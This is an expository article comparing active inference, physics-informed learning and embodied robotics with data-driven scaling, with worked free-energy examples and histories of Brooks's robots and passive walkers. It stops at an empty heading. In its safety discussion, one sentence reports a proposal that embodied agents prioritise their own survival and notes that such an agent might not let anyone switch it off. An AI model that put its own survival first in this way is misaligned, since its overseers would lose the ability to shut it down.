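# First-Principles and Embodied AI as Alternatives to Data-Driven Scaling

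## What first principles, embodiment and scaling mean

Most of today's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network on large amounts of text, images and other data. For some years, they have improved these systems mainly through data-driven scaling, which means making the networks bigger and using more data and computation.

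First-principles AI and embodied AI are two proposed alternatives to data-driven scaling. First-principles AI would derive a system's design from a theory of intelligent agents, or from known scientific laws, before fitting anything to data. Embodied AI would put the system in a closed loop, usually through a physical body, so that what it does changes what it senses next. The two are easy to confuse because the same researchers often argue for both. Each term also has more than one meaning.

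### How a large model learns from data

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, an algorithm gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Language models usually learn by predicting the next fragment of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody specifies which features the network should detect. In an image model, the early layers learn to detect edges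 and the deeper ones learn to detect faces or objects, because detecting these features reduces the error.

In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower sets of examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the developers train the model again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the report, larger training runs drove most of the earlier gains, but since January 2025 more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. So scaling now covers more than size, and criticism of ever-larger pre-training runs alone does not address a good part of current practice.

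### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training examples come, together with how often each occurs. A driving system whose data come from dry Californian streets has a training distribution with almost no snow in it. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that examples in use will come from the same distribution, an assumption that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likens to a contract. A little arithmetic shows what happens when the contract fails. Let r be a model's error on its training examples, R(P) its average error over the whole training distribution P, and R(Q) its average error over the conditions Q in which people use it. Then

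R(Q) = r + [R(P) − r] + [R(Q) − R(P)]

Classical theory bounds only the first bracket, the gap between a model's training examples and the distribution they were drawn from. The second bracket is zero when Q equals P, but otherwise it can be large even for a model that makes no errors on its training data.

Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well when Q differs in kind from P. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) separates milder differences from harder ones by comparing each event's probability in training with its probability in use, and taking the lowest ratio among events that are reasonably common in use. If that ratio is above zero, none of these events was vanishingly rare in training, and a mathematical guarantee of good performance can still hold. If it is zero, use may include situations that never occurred in training, and the guarantee no longer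 holds. The paper acknowledges that most of the cases people care about in practice are of this harder kind.

More can go wrong for a system that acts. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes in the starting state, in the observations, in how the environment responds to actions and in the reward. For a household robot, these might be an unfamiliar kitchen, a smeared lens, a heavier pan and a new instruction, possibly all at once.

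### Priors, sample efficiency and world models

A prior is an assumption that designers build into a system before it sees data, for example that the world consists of objects which persist and move smoothly. A system is more sample-efficient when it needs less data or experience to reach a given level of performance. Priors and sample efficiency are closely linked, which makes test scores hard to interpret. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that a developer with unlimited priors or training data can get a system to any level of skill at a task, so its score reveals little about its ability to learn. Chollet proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after accounting for its priors and experience. He also distinguished situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developer. This second, stricter test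 matters for first-principles AI because a designer who knows the test conditions can write the answer into the priors.

Driving is a popular example. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 news article in Transformer, compares the 50 supervised hours its writer needed to qualify for a Florida licence with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis have driven, plus billions in simulation. The contrast is real but cruder than it looks, because the writer already had years of experience seeing and moving, on top of whatever evolution supplies, and Waymo's total counts every mile its cars have driven, not just those they needed to become competent.

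A world model is the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it by function, as a model that takes a history of observations and actions, and optionally a sequence of actions the system might try next, and predicts whatever matters for the task. The prediction need not be an image. For example, a person reaching for a cup anticipates its weight only roughly, yet shapes the hand before touching it. A policy, by contrast, maps observations to actions and may make no explicit prediction. Wang and colleagues include both learned and hybrid world models, so having a world model does not by itself place a system in either the scaling camp or the first-principles one.

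### Two senses of "first principles"

Some researchers use "first principles" to mean a theory of the agent. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) ask what intelligence must be, given that intelligent systems exist in a universe like ours, and try to deduce the answer from what any physical system needs to persist. They arrive at active inference, a theory in which perception, learning and action all reduce a single quantity, and they contrast the resulting designs with "merely adding more data, parameters, or layers". The paper proposes a decade-long research programme and does not report results. All its authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference.

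Others use "first principles" to mean the known laws of a domain, which requires no theory of intelligence. Weather forecasting is the clearest example. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) solves the basic equations of atmospheric motion, as *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (2026) describes, and adds approximate formulas for processes such as convection, radiation and turbulence. *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) points out that the equations rest on simplified assumptions about the atmosphere, which limit how well such models can capture rare or complex events.

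Laws can also enter a system that learns. This is physics-informed machine learning, which *Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes as building a model from both data and prior physical knowledge. There are three ways to do it, and *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of work on predicting equipment failure, separates them by how firmly they bind. Take a network that is to predict a frictionless pendulum, whose energy never changes. Its designer can

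- choose training data in which energy stays constant, which favours the right behaviour and forbids nothing;
- build the law into the structure of the network, so that no setting of the weights can violate it;
- add a penalty to the training error whenever a prediction gains or loses energy, which discourages violations without excluding them.

Active inference is a theory of agents, while forecasting the weather from physical laws relies on equations for air, so the success or failure of one is not evidence for or against the other. A single system can still combine different senses of "first principles". The game-playing program in *AXIOM* (2025) takes its learning rule from active inference, but it also has built-in assumptions that a scene consists of objects, and that these move in roughly straight segments and interact only occasionally. These assumptions are modelled on the core assumptions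 that people bring to learning, not derived from active inference.

### Three senses of "embodiment"

Engineers usually use "embodied system" to mean a robot. In a post for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Shaoshan Liu and Shuang Wu trace the idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise from a machine's simple physical interactions with its environment, without internal representations. Later researchers in robotics and psychology gave the body a larger role, arguing that it shapes thought as well as carrying it out.

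In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) describe anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from the result as embodied, even if it is not a robot. Their example is an intelligent router in a telecommunications network, which senses traffic, directs it and adapts. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, because those systems learn almost entirely from their own interactions with users. An AI agent that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is a borderline case under this definition. It acts and senses in a loop, but its weights do not change while it works, so it learns only in the weak sense that it can use what has just happened.

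Internal embodiment is a further idea, and much rarer in practice. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) use the term for a persistent model of the agent's own internal state, much as an animal monitors its temperature or blood sugar and keeps it within narrow limits. A robot with a battery gauge would qualify only if it had to keep its own charge within bounds and the charge altered what it did. Kadambi and colleagues observe that most AI research concerns external embodiment, meaning interaction with the world, and that to their knowledge all tests of embodiment in models that combine language with images or video have focused on it too.

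### Where knowledge comes from, and whether the system acts

A system's source of knowledge and its ability to act are independent of each other. All four combinations exist.

| System | Main source of knowledge | Does it act on what it senses? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained only on text | Data | No |
| Robot foundation model, such as OpenVLA | Data | Yes, through a robot body |
| Physics-based weather model, such as the IFS | Physical laws | No |
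| Active-inference game player, such as AXIOM | A theory of agents and priors about objects, then its own play | Yes, in simulated games |

The middle column describes a matter of degree. AXIOM still learns from 10,000 steps of play in each game. Weather models range from those that solve physical equations to those that learn entirely from data. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's archive of reconstructed past weather. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) rates the single forecasts of such models as comparable with those of ECMWF's equation-based IFS, while requiring negligible computation. ECMWF now runs its own learned model alongside the IFS. Another model, NGCM, solves equations for large-scale motion and learns the small-scale processes from data. Even purely learned models may depend partly on physics, since, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), their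 training data includes the output of equation-based models as well as archives like ERA5.

The second row of the table describes what the industry now usually means by "embodied AI". A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The robotic versions are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note that people often discuss these models in terms of scaling, expecting them to become general as data and model size grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Google's Gemini Robotics and the robot model GR00T N1 as general-purpose AI, in the same table as GPT-5. Liu and Wu call it a common but incorrect belief that embodied AI is just a foundation model running inside a robot. Their objection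 is reasonable under the term's older meaning, but the newer usage is established. Under that usage, embodiment is not in itself an alternative to scaling, because a company can give a model a body and keep scaling it.

### Where the positions part

The camps differ on four practical questions, and the first is how much data a system needs. AXIOM's designers report that it masters simple games within those 10,000 steps, which would be strikingly little data. But Chollet also counts the priors that designers build into a system. If someone has to rework those priors for every new task, the system saves data only by using more human labour.

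The second dispute is about unfamiliar conditions. The laws of physics hold even in storms that no archive contains, and *AI4X Roadmap* suggests on similar grounds that hybrids of physics and learning "may generalize better to unseen scenarios". That advantage is not guaranteed, because a model can apply a correct law through a poor approximation, and broad enough training data leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar to a learned model. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), learned models also gain an unfair advantage when forecasts are scored against the same kind of archive the models trained on. Paolo and colleagues list generalisation among the open problems of embodied AI too.

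The debate in robotics is about what is scarce. Language models could be trained on data from the internet, but there is no comparable store of observations paired with the commands that moved a robot. Domae and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the work of getting a shared model to run on a particular robot can be solved with more data, and how much will remain engineering.

The fourth question is safety. Paolo and colleagues expect embodied agents to be easier to align with human values, because adjusting a goal is simpler than editing a vast body of data. They also want these agents to prioritize their own survival, so it is unclear whether such an agent would let anyone switch it off.

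## The case for deriving an agent from a theory

Friston and colleagues derive active inference from physics, specifically the free energy principle, a mathematical description of systems that keep their form while the world around them changes. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, the electrical engineer de Vries (2026) makes the practical case for building robots on the theory.

### From persisting systems to agents

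A distinct object has a boundary that limits how the outside affects the inside. Air temperature, for example, acts directly on a person's skin but not on the internal organs. Friston and colleagues argue that such a boundary can last in a changing world only if the system predicts and controls what happens at the boundary. This requires, at least implicitly, a generative model, which is a statistical model of how outside events cause what the system senses. A person whose body temperature stays near 37°C remains in conditions that are probable under this model, and so keeps gathering evidence for it. Friston and colleagues call this self-evidencing, and they define intelligence as the capacity for it.

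De Vries sets out the mathematical version, which needs three assumptions:

- the system and its surroundings change under regular forces plus random noise;
- the probability of finding them in any particular state stays constant over time, so the system keeps its recognisable form;
- the system's sensors and actions form a layer, called a Markov blanket, that separates its internal states from the outside world.

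These imply that the system's internal states and actions tend to move towards conditions that are probable for a system of its kind, and to return there when noise pushes them away. Treating this movement as inference also requires interpreting the internal states as beliefs about the outside world. De Vries acknowledges that the equations do not force that interpretation. In an artificial agent, the designer decides how internal states encode beliefs.

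The argument shows that a system which persists can be understood as minimising free energy. It does not establish that a machine built to minimise free energy will behave intelligently, which is what an engineer needs. The case for building such machines therefore depends on how useful the resulting formulas are.

### Free energy, perception and learning

Free energy scores a belief against an observation. Call the observation y, and call the hidden state of the world, which the agent cannot observe directly, x. The generative model p supplies p(x), the probability of each state beforehand, and p(y|x), the probability of the observation in each state. The agent's belief q(x) assigns its own probability to each state. Variational free energy is then

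F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x)] − E_q[ln p(y|x)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. E_q is an average weighted by q. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity, the first term, is how far the belief has moved from where it started. Accuracy, the second, is how well the belief accounts for the observation. Because the logarithms are natural, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

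A robot arm has to pick up an object that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The arm's camera identifies the correct side 90% of the time, and it reports "left".

| Belief that the object is on the left | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignoring the camera) | 0 | −1.204 | 1.204 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | −0.325 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 (trusting the camera too much) | 0.637 | −0.127 | 0.764 |

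Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.9, which has a free energy of 0.693. This equals −ln 0.5, where 0.5 is the probability of a "left" reading under the model. Every other belief has a higher free energy, so free energy is an upper bound on how improbable the observation was.

The agent perceives by adjusting q to lower F, and learns by adjusting the model more slowly for the same purpose. For instance, if the camera often proved wrong, the arm would lower its estimate of the camera's reliability. Friston and colleagues treat the choice between whole models as a slower version of the same process. They expect the complexity term to reduce overfitting and allow a system to learn from less data, because it penalises detail that does not improve predictions.

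### Choosing an action

An agent that is choosing an action has no observation to score yet, so it has to forecast one for each plan. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the usual formula for the expected free energy of a plan u:

G(u) = − E[ln p̃(y)] − E[D[q(x|y,u) ‖ q(x|u)]]

The preference distribution p̃(y) gives high probability to the observations that the agent should seek. q(x|u) is the agent's belief about the state if it follows the plan, and q(x|y,u) is that belief updated with the observation. Both averages run over the observations that the agent predicts under the plan. The first measures how well the plan satisfies the preferences. The second is expected information gain, or how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. A lower G is better, so the formula subtracts both averages.

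*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) rewrites expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the states the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state. Switching on the light in a dark room, for example, reduces ambiguity.

In de Vries's version, the agent then assigns higher probabilities to plans with lower G, adjusting for habit and for how far each plan departs from what the model predicts. It takes the first action, observes the result, updates its beliefs and starts again.

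### Whether to look before reaching

Suppose the arm has not yet used its camera. It can reach for one side immediately, or look first and reach for the side the camera shows. Its preferences are 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure, and looking carries no penalty.

| | Reach at once | Look first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Preference score | −1.204 | −0.325 |
| Information from looking | 0 | 0.368 |
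| Information from reaching | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Expected free energy | 0.511 | −0.368 |

Reaching at once has a preference score of 0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1, or −1.204. Looking first changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, which raises the score to −0.325. Both plans reveal where the object was, since a failed reach shows that it was on the other side. Each plan therefore gains ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information, so looking first is better by the difference in preference scores, 0.879 nats.

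That difference comes entirely from the preference scores. An ordinary Bayesian planner, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, would make the same choice if its utilities were the logarithms of these preferences. The planner needs no separate term for curiosity, because looking raises its chance of success. Friston and colleagues contrast active inference with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise reward, and argue that curiosity is as fundamental to intelligence as reward. But as Wei points out, the optimal policy for maximising reward under uncertainty already balances exploration against exploitation, so an agent that looks before it reaches is not evidence for active inference in particular.

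### When the two criteria differ

The information term can change the agent's choice when the planner can consider only fixed sequences of actions, as in the original form of expected free energy. The plan "look, then reach left" ignores what the camera shows, so its chance of success is 0.5 and its preference score is −1.204, the same as for reaching at once. A planner that counted only preferences would rank the two equally. The information term adds 0.368 nats for looking and breaks the tie, after which the arm can update its belief and plan again. Wei shows more generally that the information term can compensate for a planner's failure to anticipate what it will learn. The proof limits how far such an agent falls short of the optimal one, but it assumes, among other things, that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, and the reaching task never yields more than 0.693.

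Newer versions of active inference can plan how they will react to what they observe. This planning already accounts for the usefulness of information, so the information term is a bonus, and its effect depends on how strong the agent's preferences are. Wei shows that if a designer multiplies all rewards by λ, the bonus has a weight of 1/λ relative to reward. An agent with very strong preferences therefore behaves like an ordinary reward-seeker, while one with weak preferences can be distracted by information.

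Suppose the arm has looked, is 90% sure that the object is on the left, and has one move remaining. It can reach for the object, or it can open a drawer that is irrelevant to the task and equally likely to hold either of two things. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, reaching has an expected free energy of 0 and opening the drawer has 1.609, so the arm reaches. With preferences of 0.55 and 0.45, the figures are 0.293 and 0.105, so the arm opens the drawer. An ordinary planner would reach in both cases.

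*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tests an active-inference agent against a planner that looks equally far ahead but counts only rewards. In the simulated tasks, an agent can gather observations before committing to an answer, but each observation reduces its reward. When only one type of observation was available, both succeeded 99.5% of the time. In a diagnosis task with a choice of two tests, the active-inference agent succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the reward-only planner, and earned more reward. The reward-only planner looked only three steps ahead in that task, so the result does not show an advantage over an optimal planner.

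Other results were less favourable. In a task with mild penalties for mistakes, the active-inference agent explored too much. When it inspected eight components for faults, it diagnosed 87.9% of them correctly, against 73.0% for the reward-only planner, but lost so much reward to testing that it earned less overall. Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 simple tasks at random and searched for the best weight to give information in each. With the weight they derived from active inference, the agent came close to the best available reward in 9% of tasks when it planned one step ahead and in 32% when it planned three.

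They also give the final, committing action no credit for the information it reveals. In the reaching example, this rule would add 0.368 nats to the value of looking first, so the agent would accept a penalty of up to 1.247 nats to look, compared with 0.879 for an ordinary planner. How much an active-inference agent will give up for information therefore depends partly on how its actions are scored.

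### The engineering case

If ordinary planners often make the same decisions as active-inference agents, the case for active inference depends more on what it offers engineers. The humanoid robots in the 2025 RoboCup football final played without human control, but de Vries thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the champions. A conventional robot has separate modules for perception, planning, control and learning, each with its own objective and software, and it often fails at the connections between them. An active-inference robot would use one model and one objective for everything. If its view of the ball was blocked, it would move to see better because doing so lowered its expected free energy, so it wouldn't need a separate exploration module.

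De Vries also argues that a robot needs structured beliefs, not just a general signal of surprise or novelty. Such a signal indicates that something is uncertain but not what, so the robot cannot work out which action would resolve the uncertainty.

The proposed method is message passing on a factor graph, a diagram that divides a large model into pieces involving only a few variables each. Each piece combines the results from its neighbours with its own part of the model, then passes on a summary. In De Vries's example, which has seven variables that can each take ten values, calculating the probabilities for one variable directly takes about a million operations, while message passing takes a few hundred.

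This arrangement should suit machines whose working conditions keep changing. When one sensor reading changes, only the nearby parts of the graph need to update immediately. A car that has milliseconds to avoid a collision can act on whatever beliefs it has reached by then, and a drone with a low battery can pass fewer messages and produce a rougher answer. However, De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated", since most of the claimed advantages are supported only by small-scale experiments. Friston and colleagues were more optimistic in the 2024 version of their white paper, where the roadmap allotted one year to the stage they equate with artificial general intelligence.

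### Whether the principle is too general

A principle that applies to everything cannot explain what is special about intelligent systems. Friston and colleagues accept that one can describe anything that exists as making inferences, even a rock, whose solid interior indicates that its surroundings are below its melting point. They also cite a proof that all "canonical" neural networks minimise free energy. If that proof extends to today's large models, the free energy principle gives no reason to prefer an active-inference agent to a scaled-up network.

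Friston and colleagues see this generality as a strength because it connects existing methods and suggests ways to refine them. Researchers can also test particular agents built on the theory, as Cooper and Velasquez did, but a poor result would count against that agent's model or formula without refuting the principle itself. Another reply is that engineers do not need the physics. De Vries reaches the same methods from a 1946 proof by the physicist Richard Cox that rational beliefs must follow the rules of probability, given a few modest assumptions. This argument has a firmer basis, but it leads first to Bayesian inference, which many researchers use without adopting active inference.

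Friston and colleagues acknowledge that active inference does not specify how to implement it in a particular system. They add that important parts of natural intelligence may depend on details of evolutionary history that first principles cannot easily predict.

Even the formula for choosing actions needs an added assumption. Cooper and Velasquez cite earlier work by Beren Millidge and colleagues, who found that extending variational free energy into the future does not by itself make an agent explore. De Vries gets exploration by adding prior beliefs that favour informative observations, and the exact form of these beliefs yields the usual formula. A critic could fairly object that the designer has added the curiosity rather than derived it. De Vries replies that it arises naturally in large agents composed of smaller ones. Random fluctuations average out in such agents, so the remaining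 uncertainty concerns the world, and they can reduce it by exploring. Wei cautions that the derivation behind this idea assumes a "precise agent", and that nobody has established whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

The choice of formula can change what an agent does. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) tested several in a simulated T-shaped maze, where a cue indicates which arm holds a reward. The agent that minimised expected free energy failed to plan for collecting the reward after seeing the cue. An agent using another formula from the active-inference literature, the constrained Bethe free energy, did better at this.

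### Who chooses the model and the preferences

In the reaching example, a designer decided that the object could be in two places, how far to trust the camera, and how much success mattered. These choices did not come from active inference, and neither did AXIOM's assumptions about objects. De Vries criticises reinforcement learning because a person has to write a reward function that works in every situation a robot will meet, which is notoriously difficult. Someone who specifies a preference distribution faces much the same problem.

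De Vries answers that an agent's preferences belong to the same model as everything else, so the agent can refine them through experience. The hope is that a designer could specify only the outcome, such as a clean floor, and let the robot work out the rest. This requires structure learning, in which the agent selects the form of its own model. To predict a ball's flight, for example, it would decide whether to include the wind and seek the observations that would best help it decide. De Vries says it is still an open question how to combine structure learning with message passing.

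The designer must also choose the scale of the preferences, which affects how much information counts relative to reward. Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference removes the need to tune the weight on information, because it fixes that weight at 1 when information and preferences are both in nats. But the rewards in their tasks are arbitrary points, such as 10 for a correct answer and −100 for a wrong one, which they add directly to the nats. Multiplying every point value by ten would not change the behavior of a planner that counted only rewards. For the active-inference agent, by Wei's formula, information would then count for a tenth as much.

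### Whether the calculations remain feasible

Exact Bayesian inference requires a sum over every possible combination of values for the unknowns. In De Vries's example, a model has 80 parameters that can each take ten values, so calculating how well it explains the data would require a sum of 10^80 terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. Neural-network training avoids such sums because it looks for a single set of weights.

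The standard reply is variational inference. The designer restricts q to a manageable family of beliefs, such as bell curves, and searches it for the belief with the lowest free energy. This replaces an impossible sum with an optimisation problem that computers already handle well. The answer is approximate, and it may be poor if no belief in the family resembles the true one. De Vries considers the approximation worthwhile because a rough answer in time is more useful to a robot than an exact one that arrives too late.

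Planning adds further computation, because the agent has to consider what it might observe after each action and what it would do next. With six possible tests and two results for each, every further step multiplies the branches by 12. Cooper and Velasquez report that exact planning is practical for only two or three steps once there are more than three kinds of observation. In their largest version of a task in which a rover searches for valuable rocks, planning three steps ahead was computationally infeasible. When planning two steps ahead, the active-inference agent earned the same reward as the reward-only planner.

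Sampling promising branches instead of examining them all raised the active-inference agent's success from 75% to 96% on a grid of 36 cells with one hidden target. Cooper and Velasquez also handled a task with 65,536 possible states, although its 16 components could each be tracked separately. In all of these experiments, the agent started with a model of the task that its designers had written, so none tested whether it could learn one.

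## The case for starting from a body

Unlike the designers of those active-inference agents, Rodney Brooks thought robots could do most things without a ready-made model of the task. In *Intelligence without Representation*, finished in 1987 and published in 1991, he argued that AI researchers had started with the wrong problems. They worked on logic and planning and assumed that others would add vision later. Brooks pointed out that evolution took much longer to produce animals that could see and move about in a changing world than to get from those animals to human reasoning. He concluded that perception and movement were the hard part and that researchers should start there. But the time evolution took is weak evidence of difficulty, since reasoning may have come late because few animals had much use for it.

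Brooks found better evidence in the history of robotics. Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI developed around 1970, turned its camera images into a description of the room in formal logic, which a planning program used to work out a sequence of actions. This succeeded only because the rooms were bare, the lighting was even and the faces of each block were different colours. In the 1980s, engineers working on a driverless vehicle for the US defence department had the same difficulty outdoors. Early programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and often got it badly wrong. Two teams then got their vehicles to drive with a simpler method, finding the road in the camera image and steering to stay on it. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot needs to remember less if it can look again.

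### One robot, layer by layer

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. It is a network of finite-state machines, each of which has a few possible states and switches between them when a signal arrives or a timer runs out. The designer builds one layer of machines, tests it until it produces a complete behaviour, and then adds another on top. A higher layer can replace the signals inside a lower one, but the lower layer keeps working if the higher one fails.

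Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had 12 sonar sensors, each measuring the distance to the nearest object in one direction. It had three layers:

1. **Avoid.** One machine stops the robot if something is directly ahead. Another treats every nearby object as a push, adds the pushes together, and makes the robot turn and move away if the total is large enough. With only this layer, Allen stays still until someone approaches, then retreats.
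2. **Wander.** About every ten seconds, a machine picks a random direction. The layer combines this with the pushes from the first layer and sends the result to the motors in place of the first layer's command. Allen now roams the room without hitting anything.
3. **Explore.** This layer chooses a distant place that the sonar shows to be open, and replaces the random direction with the direction of that place. Obstacles still push Allen off course, so the layer keeps track of how far the robot has moved and corrects its heading.

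Allen could therefore cross a room full of moving people without any central description of the room. It still needed some memory, because the top layer had to store a goal. At first, its network ran as a simulation on a separate computer connected to the robot by a cable.

Herbert, a later robot, collected drinks cans. Jonathan Connell built it so that it remembered nothing for longer than three seconds and its behaviours could not send messages to each other. The robot used a laser scanner to find can-like shapes and moved until its arm faced one. The arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, without receiving any signal that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would therefore carry the can off as if it had found it. To get back, it followed rules such as "after going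 south through a door, turn left", and used a different set of rules depending on whether its fingers were holding something.

Herbert did not plan routes or make maps, though observers thought it did both. It is less clear how well it worked. Brooks reported more than 100 successful pick-ups but only one demonstration of the whole task, and a critic later noted that there was no record of a flawless run. Engineers who tried the architecture also found that upper layers interfered with lower ones, so a small change to the vehicle could require redesigning the entire controller.

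### How far such control can go

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he accepts that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. He compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at its shape and the shape of the gap. A correct move never causes trouble later, so the player doesn't need to plan ahead. On this account, Brooks's approach works when an agent can perceive enough from where it stands to determine a safe next action.

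Kirsh lists five kinds of activity for which that is not enough:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, including future dangers;
- following a recipe or taking advice, which means translating someone else's point of view into one's own;
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs;
- creative activity, including much of language.

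Most ordinary tasks mix these with simpler control. Someone making tea for guests can pour and stir without much thought, but first has to work out how many cups to bring. How they arrange the cups on a tray depends on what is still to come and on the route to the parlour.

Kirsh also doubts that control of this kind transfers to new tasks. If a robot recognises a Coke can by a streak of red and a shiny curve, nothing it has learned will help it pick up a coffee cup. The two are similar only under a more abstract description, such as "a small rigid container". To have that concept, the robot would need to be able to apply it to unfamiliar objects and combine it with other concepts. Recovering from failure raises the same difficulty. A radio repairer whose usual fixes do not work can reason about what might be causing the fault, but a robot with a short list of responses can only try each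 one.

Brooks thought his critics had misread him. He rejected central models and symbols that a program can manipulate, but he allowed a robot to hold partial models of the world. His example was Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built to navigate offices. Whenever Toto found a new landmark, such as a corridor, a free finite-state machine began to represent it and linked to the machines for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the machine for that place. Activation spread from link to link, adding up the distance, until it reached the machine for Toto's current position and indicated which way to go. This gave Toto the shortest route without a central map.

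Toto partly answers Kirsh's second point, because it could head for places it could not sense, but it could not take advice or wrap a parcel. Brooks nevertheless believed that his approach would eventually account for all of human intelligence, with thought emerging as robots coped with more complex surroundings. He called this an empirical question and conceded that nobody yet knew whether the method would scale. None of the robots he described came close to doing the other things on Kirsh's list, so the evidence favoured Kirsh on abstract thought. But Kirsh argued only that an agent needs concepts, and he allowed that a system might have them without storing anything recognisable as a symbol. A large neural network could in principle meet that requirement.

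### Bodies that replace computation

Allen and Herbert still had controllers. In the late 1980s, the engineer Tad McGeer showed that a machine can walk without one. He published the theory in *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990). A passive walker is a set of hinged legs that walks down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum while the other carries the weight.

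A wheel with spokes but no rim shows why such a machine can be stable. Suppose that all its weight is at the hub and that it rolls down a slope from one spoke to the next. Let K be its energy of motion just after a spoke lands. Gravity adds the same amount, G, during every step, and the next impact leaves a fraction k of the total, so

K(next) = k × (K + G)

The wheel settles at the speed where K = kG/(1 − k), as long as the slope is steep enough to keep it rolling. If a push makes it go faster, it loses more energy at the next impact, and each impact multiplies the excess energy by k. With 12 spokes, k is cos² 30°, or 0.75, so less than a quarter of the excess is left after five steps. The collisions correct the wheel's speed without a feedback controller to measure the error.

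Two legs are harder to analyse, and the builder has to find masses, lengths and foot shapes that make the motion stable. McGeer's walkers had paired legs that kept them from tipping sideways. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first machine to walk in three dimensions on just two legs with knees.

Passive walkers cannot walk on level ground, where gravity supplies no energy. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, replaced gravity with small motors in three robots, from Cornell, Delft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers compare walkers of different sizes by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. For a passive walker this is simply the sine of the slope, or about 0.05 on a slope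 of 3°. The total figures for powered walking are:

| Walker | Energy used per unit of weight and distance |
|---|---|
| Cornell biped | about 0.2 |
| Human | about 0.2 |
| Honda's ASIMO | about 3.2 |

According to Machine Design's *They walk like men* (2005), the Cornell robot weighed about 13 kg and used about 11 watts. At a cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of 0.2, that implies a speed of a little over 0.4 metres per second, a slow walking pace. ASIMO used about 16 times as much energy for its weight over the same distance, but Honda had designed its control system for stability and smooth motion rather than economy. ASIMO could also turn, stop and climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could only walk on flat floors. The Cornell robot's builders had saved computation by putting their knowledge of mechanics into the legs, so a new task might have required new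 legs.

A suitable body can also make learning easier. Pattie Maes and Brooks gave a six-legged robot a belly switch that detected falls, and had each leg learn when to move. The robot reliably learned to walk on alternate sets of three legs in a minute or two, after about 20 attempts per leg. It had little to learn because its designers had already supplied the leg movements.

### Kittens and babies

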